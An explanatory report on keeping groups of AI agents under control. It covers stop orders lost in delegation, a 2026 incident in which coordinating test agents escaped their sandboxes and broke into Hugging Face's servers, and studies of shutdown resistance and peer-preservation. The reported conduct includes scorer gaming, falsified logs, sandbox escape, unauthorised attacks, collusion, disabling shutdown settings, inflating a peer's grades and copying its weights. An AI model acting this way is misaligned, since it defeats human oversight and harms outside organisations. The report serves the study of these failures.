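# Controlling groups of AI agents: shutdown, delegation, monitoring and the research that could make them safer

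## What changes when there are many AI agents to control instead of one?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a task. In most current agents, the model is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. Ordinary software turns the model's output into actions, such as running a program or sending a message, and feeds the results back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes what happened and starts again. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. To stay in control of an agent, a principal has to be able to stop, instruct and watch it. Most safety research has dealt with one agent at a time.

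Some terms from that research also come up with groups. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer, and people who monitor an agent can read this as well as check its actions. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, for instance by altering the tests that check its code. An agent is corrigible if it is willing to let humans correct it or switch it off. Words like "willing" and "plan" describe patterns of behaviour, and Reid and colleagues caution that they imply no human-like understanding or intent.

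Agents form a group once they can affect what the others do or know, for example by writing a file that another agent reads or by starting other agents. An agent that splits up a task is an orchestrator, and the agents that receive the parts are sub-agents. A delegation chain is the sequence of hand-offs from a principal through one or more agents to the agent that acts. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces a hand-off in one of the simplest, Mistral Vibe. The parent agent calls a tool, much as it would to open a file. The tool creates a new agent with its own message history and runs it until it finishes, while the parent waits. The tool then returns the new agent's output to the parent, along with summaries of what the new agent's tools did. A guard allows hand-offs only to agent types labelled as sub-agents, so that the parent does not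 accidentally hand work to an agent with permission to change files.

Even in this tidy arrangement, the sub-agent starts without seeing the parent's conversation with its principal, and the parent doesn't get back the full record of the sub-agent's work. An invented example with a small group of agents shows the consequences more clearly than a real case such as the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents began to coordinate.

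### A group of seventeen agents

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its payment system to new software. The agent acts as orchestrator and starts four sub-agents, one each for the database, the web pages, the tests and the notices to customers. Each of the four starts three more. That makes 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 agents on three levels. Twelve delegation chains, each with three hand-offs, run from the shop to the agents at the bottom, but the shop has exchanged messages only with the orchestrator.

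Halfway through, the shop notices that some customers are paying twice, and it orders the orchestrator to stop. The orchestrator does, but whether the other sixteen agents stop depends on how the software runs them. In Mistral Vibe, the sub-agent runs inside the parent's process, so ending that process ends both. Sub-agents on separate machines, with their own instructions and passwords, can keep running. The orchestrator could pass the order down, but if each of the sixteen hand-offs worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole group would stop in only about 44% of cases. This would happen even if all seventeen agents were perfectly corrigible, because some would not receive the order.

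The shop had also told the orchestrator to leave last year's orders alone because its accountants were auditing them. The orchestrator passes this on as "do not change closed orders". The database sub-agent finds that a few of last year's orders are still open and tells an agent below it to convert every open order. That agent does so, which spoils the audit even though it followed the instruction it received.

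Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that delegation chains can distort goals in this way, and compare the corruption of messages in a network to the children's game of telephone. To measure how fast facts are lost, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, in a different style each time, and tested after each rewrite how well it could answer ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If each rewrite lost the same share, the loss would be roughly 6% per rewrite, or about 16% over the three hand-offs in the shop's chains. This is a rough guide at best, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and a request to make an article funny invites changes that a request to fix a database does not.

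Meanwhile, one agent at the bottom copies the customer table to a test server because realistic data makes tests better. Another, working under a different sub-agent, opens the test server to the internet so the shop's designers can see the new pages. Somebody else's sub-agent switches off the server's logs to save disk space. A reviewer who saw only one of these actions might well approve it. Together, the three actions expose the customer records to the internet and leave no trace of who took them.

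Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues that paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that had fewer safeguards. Each model was given the parts of a task that suited it. When the task was to write code with security holes, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment modelled a malicious person dividing up the work, so it is evidence of what a group can do, but not strong evidence of how often agents would cause harm unprompted. Still, it shows that testing each model alone is not enough to declare the combination safe. Reid and colleagues make the more general point that failures "do not decompose across individual agents", so whoever governs the group has to govern the interactions.

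### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The shop's agents all serve one principal. Agents with different purposes can fail in other ways. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share an objective. To demonstrate it, researchers trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Although both models had the goal of clearing the road, together they failed to do so in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

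Conflict covers agents whose objectives differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for some agent without being worse for another. For example, in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about each other. The agents took one another's changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage them. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce.

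Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold goods in a simulated market, each told to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings.

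Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, because a more capable agent may just be better at getting its way. Anthropic's results only partly fit that view. Mythos 5 made peace far more often than the older models, but models of its class often locked other agents out first and negotiated afterwards. Making every agent faithful to its own principal would not rule out conflict either, because two principals may want incompatible things and their agents would then pursue them.

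For a group like the shop's, miscoordination is mostly a delegation problem, because sub-agents work from different assumptions when nobody tells them to use the same ones. Delegation can also cause conflict, when an orchestrator hands out tasks that cannot all succeed. Collusion matters most for monitoring. Many proposals for overseeing AI use one model to check another, and Hammond and colleagues point out that this fails if the two models cooperate. Collusion also matters for shutdown, if agents help one another keep running.

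The stop order that never gets past the orchestrator fits none of these categories. No agent there has the wrong objective, and nobody is cooperating who should not be. For failures of this sort the second half of the taxonomy is more useful. It lists seven risk factors, conditions that make failures likelier more or less regardless of what the agents are pursuing. Applied to the control of a group, they look like this:

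| Risk factor | Meaning | Bearing on control |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | Delegation: a sub-agent may not know why it has an instruction. Monitoring: the monitor may see less than the agents do |
| Network effects | Links between agents spread errors, and the whole behaves unlike its parts | Delegation: a mistake near the top reaches every agent below |
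| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour some behaviour over other behaviour | Shutdown: users may come to prefer agents that push on to the end of a task |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another set off feedback loops | Shutdown: damage can spread before a person reacts |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot rely on each other's promises, or bind themselves too rigidly | Shutdown: an agent that cannot go back on a commitment is hard to recall |
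| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | Monitoring: checks on single agents miss them |
| Multi-agent security | Groups offer attackers new targets and new methods | Delegation: one compromised agent can pass harmful instructions to the rest |

One network effect would be a problem for the shop from the start if its orchestrator made sixteen copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a shared project the same name. That was only a nuisance, but agents this similar may also misread an order in the same way, and a seventeenth copy set to check their work may misread it too.

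### Who runs the group

How much anyone can do about these failures depends on who runs the agents. The shop runs all seventeen, so it can keep a list of them, limit their permissions and, if necessary, cut off the machines they run on. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance.

If the shop's agents deal with agents that belong to its bank and its courier, under rules that all the companies have agreed on, governance is federated. The shop can stop its own agents but has to ask the bank to stop the bank's, and it can monitor the bank's agents only as far as the agreement allows. On the open internet there may be no agreement, and the shop may not know whose agents it is dealing with.

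Some groups form without anyone intending it, even inside a single company. Reid and colleagues note that agents working for different employees may run into each other in a shared document, calendar or codebase. Anthropic based its three rival programmers on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. Such a group has no orchestrator to receive a stop order, and quite possibly nobody knows the group exists.

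New products make these encounters more likely. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a tool from the delivery company DoorDash that lets several people's agents add to one group order, and an OpenAI product, dots, that gives each person an agent in a space shared with teammates. The researchers simulated four settings of this kind, and in all four the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

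### How common agent teams are in late 2026

Agent teams are an everyday tool in programming but still unusual elsewhere. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found many agents but few that anyone had deliberately connected, with coding tools as the main exception. In August, Anthropic wrote that "true multiagent systems are still in their infancy", meaning systems whose agents deal with each other as lasting peers instead of calling each other like tools. In *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey by the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 77% of people who use coordinated agents reported daily use, compared with 54% of those who use a single agent.

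The best usage figures come from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which analysed data from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and more than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. In one week in June, 67.4% of users on business accounts and 63.9% of individual users never ran two tasks at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, 28.6% ran five or more agents at once at some point that week. These figures count only the threads that a person runs in parallel, not the sub-agents that an orchestrator starts on its own.

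*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found in experiments that coding agents generally start more sub-agents as tasks get harder, though Codex often used fewer than its rivals because its main agent kept part of the work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested models that were allowed, but not required, to delegate. Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 started no sub-agents on two of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started between 4 and 20 per run.

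## What happened when OpenAI's agents began to coordinate in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, which was meant to stop the agents from communicating with one another or reaching the internet. About 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a collective of agents acting offensively without authorisation.

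Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published the first as a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the second, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did from their messages and chains of thought. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

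The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task specifies a flaw in a program that the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

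### The first messages and the missed warnings

The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal server. On 12 May, two months before the attack, an agent in a training run needed a file that was missing from its task. It left a note on the server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet through the server, partly because of what others had posted.

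OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date (2026) | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
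| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents took the server down, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI closed the hole and rebuilt the server, which erased the board |
| 7–8 July | Tests resumed, and agents built a new board within a day | None until 19 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of the server's credentials | OpenAI began to stop the runs five and a half hours later |

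The alert of 27 June came closest to revealing what was happening. Responders had already worked out that agents in a test were sending one another messages, but the run continued. A week later, the leaders in charge treated the outage as an ordinary security problem, fixed it on that basis and restarted the tests. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response. This part of the account relies on OpenAI's own statements, because the terms of the independent investigation excluded how the company had handled the incident.

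### Delegation without a principal

On the evening of 8 July, an agent posted a request for help on the rebuilt server after concluding that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to obtain the flags by cheating, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check they expected.

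The next morning, another agent found the board. It had the same task as the agent that started the board and a much larger budget, so the older agent passed on its notes. The new agent became the main coordinator. It reasoned that it should set up a way to delegate and "not own everything", and it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, starting near 20% and falling to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators became busier. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator, though with so small a sample the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

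The coordinator influenced the other agents but didn't command them. Other agents made roughly nine in ten assignments, and agents could ignore any assignment. In an ordinary delegation chain, a principal starts the work and can at least tell the orchestrator to stop. Here, agents started the chains without any person asking for the work, and no single agent could have called it off.

The group did develop rules. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a proposal, and some shared resources had an owner. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not answer. A teammate looked up how the group had dealt with an earlier emergency, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then put a backup in place. The owner later returned and thanked it. At other times the rules were a formality. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds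 to veto a risky plan, then went ahead.

On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could verify the sender. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that apparently trusted a signature without checking it.

Some agents gave up their own chances for the group. Some experiments were likely to wreck the run of any agent that tried them, so the coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One recruit was told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have given in when a fellow agent argued that the result would "save hundreds".

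This let the group learn things that no agent could have learned alone, because an agent that ends its own run never sees the result. But by 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination had helped the agents and how much had distracted them.

### Who joined the attack, and who refused

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. Some agents thought the site might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to return data it should have kept private.

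At that point about 20% of the agents on the board were involved. Within hours the share passed 90%, counting only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Some of them may have taken part only briefly. By 13 July, agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

Few of the agents seem to have joined because another agent told them to. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that appeared in the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

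| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs from private datasets | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents would still have had a reason to attack without the coordinators' orders. They were stuck on the same obstacle, and they all learned of a possible way around it from the board at the same time.

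The agents generally knew they were going beyond their tasks. One noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it".

A few agents held back. One described the attack as malicious and decided to avoid it. OpenAI quotes two more that read the board and declined to join, and mentions agents that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. When another agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea because it would be manipulating a real person, and the first obeyed. The veto came from an agent with the same handle as the one that had found the credentials and opened the way into Hugging Face, so an agent could evidently object to one tactic while playing a leading part in the attack.

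None of the refusals stopped the group, and no agent is known to have warned a human. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions for attempts to warn someone. It found between three and six agents that had considered it, and none that had tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no person they could contact, and did not look for one. Some raised the alarm with the other agents on the message board instead. OpenAI's two documents mention no warning either.

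### Two accidental tests of stopping a group

OpenAI once unintentionally disrupted the group's communication when it rebuilt the server on 6 July, erasing every message on the old board. The first runs in the investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The agent that started the main board that evening did not know that others had already created one, so agents reinvented the board at least twice within about a day.

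The most likely reason is that the habit did not depend on the messages. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed. When the company later reviewed its training records, it found rare cases of agents communicating through improvised channels, and found that training had reinforced the behaviour. Wiping the server did not change the model. It also wasn't a fair test of cutting off communication, because OpenAI was trying to close a security hole and the rebuilt server still gave agents a place to leave notes.

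The other interruption came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. Nobody has explained why, but Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a point at which many of them would run out of budget. By then, all eleven agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators were no longer running, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

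The fall in activity doesn't show that a group like this collapses without its leaders. Hundreds of ordinary participants may have disappeared along with the coordinators, and the remaining agents had less reason to continue because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. The harm also continued. According to OpenAI's list of events, agents collected more credentials from Hugging Face that afternoon and copied its private code just before 01:00 on 13 July, almost a day after the mass exit. A new coordinator was at work by then. The attack ended when Hugging Face locked the agents out later on 13 July.

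Even then, agents kept looking for ways to cheat, and they turned back to OpenAI's own systems. A later wave of agents rediscovered the board and took up the practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access.

OpenAI began its deliberate shutdown that day. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of research computers. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders should pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot dismiss the alert within 30 minutes.

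Besides stopping the runs, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and rebuild the cluster. OpenAI reported on 23 July that everything running on the research model and closely related models had been shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

### Why it happened

OpenAI traces the incident to several conditions that occurred together. The first was that many tasks had no known solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may merely be very hard, but ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw.

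Agents rarely gave up, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to find and use the board. That could be because longer reasoning gives an agent more chances to try forbidden routes, or because only stuck agents reason for that long. Either way, an agent with a broken task and several days to work on it had no approved way to stop and report the problem.

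Training had also encouraged some of this behaviour. In one training run that fed into the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to touch, and were sometimes rewarded for it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during that run, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this began as a side effect of teaching models to work in teams with an approved messaging tool. In its view, the models learned that collaborating helped them, and did it even where they had not been given the tool.

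Once they were on the board, agents took on goals from one another. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its instructions covered only the target program. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no more authority than it did. Most agents already wanted information about the scorer, so they did not need their peers to give them a motive.

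Finally, OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It disabled the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents also ran without the usual system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions in a product. Nor did OpenAI use its chain-of-thought monitors, which it believes would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

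After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model compromises computer systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. With the production system prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model, the rate of such compromises could fall more than 100-fold. This encouraging result suggests that customers were at much less risk than the incident alone would imply. However, the experiments were preliminary, and they measured a model's propensity rather than the behaviour of a large group already sharing discoveries. If a 100-fold cut had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have been left, and in the incident a single agent supplied both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into its servers.

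### How far to trust the account

The records are fairly complete. Wijk and colleagues could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their data, and they estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Reaching that coverage took three visits. The roughly 285 transcripts they first worked with contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack, and they revised their findings substantially when OpenAI supplied the rest.

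The interpretation is less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read), too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators did not catch any of them lying, but could not rule it out. Rough counts of messages and participants are therefore more reliable than claims about motives or about things that agents never did. For example, the finding that no agent warned a human assumes that GPT-5.6 Sol would have recognised such a warning.

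Some of the agents had also falsified entries in their own records, in at least 96 transcripts. The known falsifications were small, obvious tests, apparently meant to help deceive the scorer rather than people. More skilful changes would have been harder to find.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove anything from the report that was not already public. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions. Six closely follow questions that the investigators had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators had no access to the research model. The agreed questions also left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training, so the explanations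 that draw on training records come from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

The 90% figure applies only to agents that had already found the board and stayed on it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never joined the group.

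### Mythos 5 agents across separate test runs

OpenAI attributed the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Less than two weeks after Hugging Face locked the agents out, a similar but much smaller incident occurred with another company's model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was running a hacking exercise in which each agent had to break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

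A single Mythos 5 agent did most of this alone. In the worst case, it invented identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. But one agent also posted messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and agents in later runs found and used them.

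Several conditions matched those at OpenAI. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out to get it. AISI says that such settings have been common in tests of advanced models, so this combination of conditions looks less rare than OpenAI's description suggests. Broken tasks cannot fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

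Ten runs of one exercise are too few to show how often agents would do this elsewhere, and AISI is not sure whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert. The agent had left accounts and files on GitHub, which AISI did not control, so AISI had to work with GitHub to remove them.

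## Do AI models resist the shutdown of other models?

AI models often resist the shutdown of other models in laboratory tests. Researchers have given models routine jobs that would lead to another model's shutdown, and models from six developers have responded by falsifying reports, turning off shutdown settings or copying the other model's files to safety. This behavior is called peer-preservation. Nobody had told the models to protect other models, and it is still unclear why they do it. Researchers have studied models' resistance to their own shutdown for longer, and that work provides a baseline for comparison and some possible explanations.

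### A model's own shutdown

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Each model worked through a list of simple maths problems, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would shut it down. A model resisted if it got around the shutdown and answered further problems.

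In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) lists results for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. With no instruction about shutdown, they resisted in 88–95% of trials. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the message added that it should allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. Its rate dropped to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

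Models obeyed the shutdown instruction consistently less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes priority. Across all the variations, some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, concludes that even a firmly worded instruction is only one of the considerations a model weighs.

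One explanation is that the models had conflicting orders to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by putting Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even trying to save work first. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs with no advance warning and in 84% when told to allow a shutdown. When told that shutdown took priority and how to allow it, Gemini complied every time, even if the message added that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under this instruction, with or without the notice about replacement. All three models always complied if the shutdown came after they had finished the maths.

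Gemini may not have taken the threat seriously anyway. In 33% of the runs where it failed to comply, its chain of thought raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The share was 89% among failures that followed a warning.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that a model that treats shutdown as an obstacle to its task is already reasoning in the way safety researchers worry about. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning for now but doesn't remove it. A member of the team replied that a goal from the prompt is much less dangerous than a goal the model carries from one task to the next, because people can override a prompt with another sentence. Either way, the models resisted because they had unfinished work, and that reason is missing when the work itself leads to another model's shutdown.

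### Stop orders that an agent can verify

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more realistic work. They took recordings of agents doing programming tasks, cut each one off at some point, inserted an order to stop, and looked at what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature on the order before responding. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 tasks, six wordings of the order and ten cut-off points. Models failed to comply in 0.8–3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests on any set.

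The signature matters because a stop order may be a forgery that an attacker has hidden in a file. In further tests without signatures, the researchers gave the models both genuine orders and planted ones. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

| Model | Ignored a genuine order, signature available | Ignored a genuine order, no signature | Obeyed a planted order, no signature |
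|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of Fable 5's apparent resistance may have been caution, since it nearly always ignored forged orders and always stopped when it could verify the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped regardless of who gave the order. Telling real orders from forged ones is harder in a group, where a sub-agent may receive every order through another agent instead of directly from the principal.

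Some agents confirmed the signature but kept working. These cases made up 60.8% of the failures in recordings of real developers' sessions, or a little under 1% of all responses. The most common reason models gave for not stopping in those sessions was that the task took priority.

These low rates don't show that shutdown resistance has declined since the maths experiment, in which Schlatter and colleagues measured tampering with the shutdown itself. Biyani and colleagues gave agents no way to tamper and instead measured whether they obeyed an order.

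### Protecting a peer

Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as an agent at an invented company and received an ordinary office task that involved a second agent, its peer. If the model did the task faithfully, the company would shut down the peer or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. There were six scenarios:

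| Scenario | Task | What counted as protecting the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial report | Grade the peer's earnings, which show a loss. The lowest grade means shutdown | Giving a higher grade |
| Evaluation | Score 20 of the peer's answers, which fall below the pass mark | Giving a passing score |
| Evaluation with access to settings | The same, with the shutdown setting within reach | Turning the setting off |
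| Evaluation with and without monitoring | The same, then carry out the shutdown | Failing to carry it out more often when supposedly unwatched |
| Moving files | Move only recent files off a server that is about to close. The peer's weights are too old | Copying the weights to the other server |
| Deleting files | Clear a server that holds the peer's weights | Copying the weights to the other server |

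In the main version of the experiment, the model retrieved a note about its past dealings with the peer. According to the note, the two had played 47 rounds of games that test cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperative peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a mixed one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1. The peer did nothing during the test and existed only in the note and the files the model had to deal with.

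A careless model might inflate grades anyway, so the researchers subtracted the rate of inflation in runs that did not mention shutdown. If a model inflated 60% of grades when a low grade meant shutdown and 10% when shutdown was not mentioned, its score would be 50 percentage points. In the monitoring scenario, they subtracted the rate in runs where the model believed people were watching. The figures for tampering and copying are the percentages of runs in which each occurred, with nothing subtracted.

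All eight models protected peers in some way, at rates of up to 99%. They protected cooperative peers more, but also protected uncooperative ones. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune article about an earlier version of the study with seven models, gives some of the highest figures. Gemini 3 Flash turned off the shutdown setting for a cooperative peer in 99.7% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of runs. Each figure is the highest rate for one model in one situation, so neither is a good guide to the typical rate.

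Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal still hinders oversight, but it is much easier to deal with than a falsified report because people know that the job has not been done.

Some models also resisted their own shutdown more often when they had a peer. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs on average when it knew of a peer, and in 1% when it did not. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a separate experiment on four models, in which self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. But Yang classed at least one of the four as fully compliant.

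### A replication, and a human colleague

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication by participants in a research fellowship, repeated the main tests on five of the eight models. In most scenarios, models again protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's group reran its unchanged setup on Gemini 3 Flash and could not reproduce its own published figures either, possibly because Google had altered the model. The 99.7% result came from Gemini 3 Flash, so it warrants particular caution.

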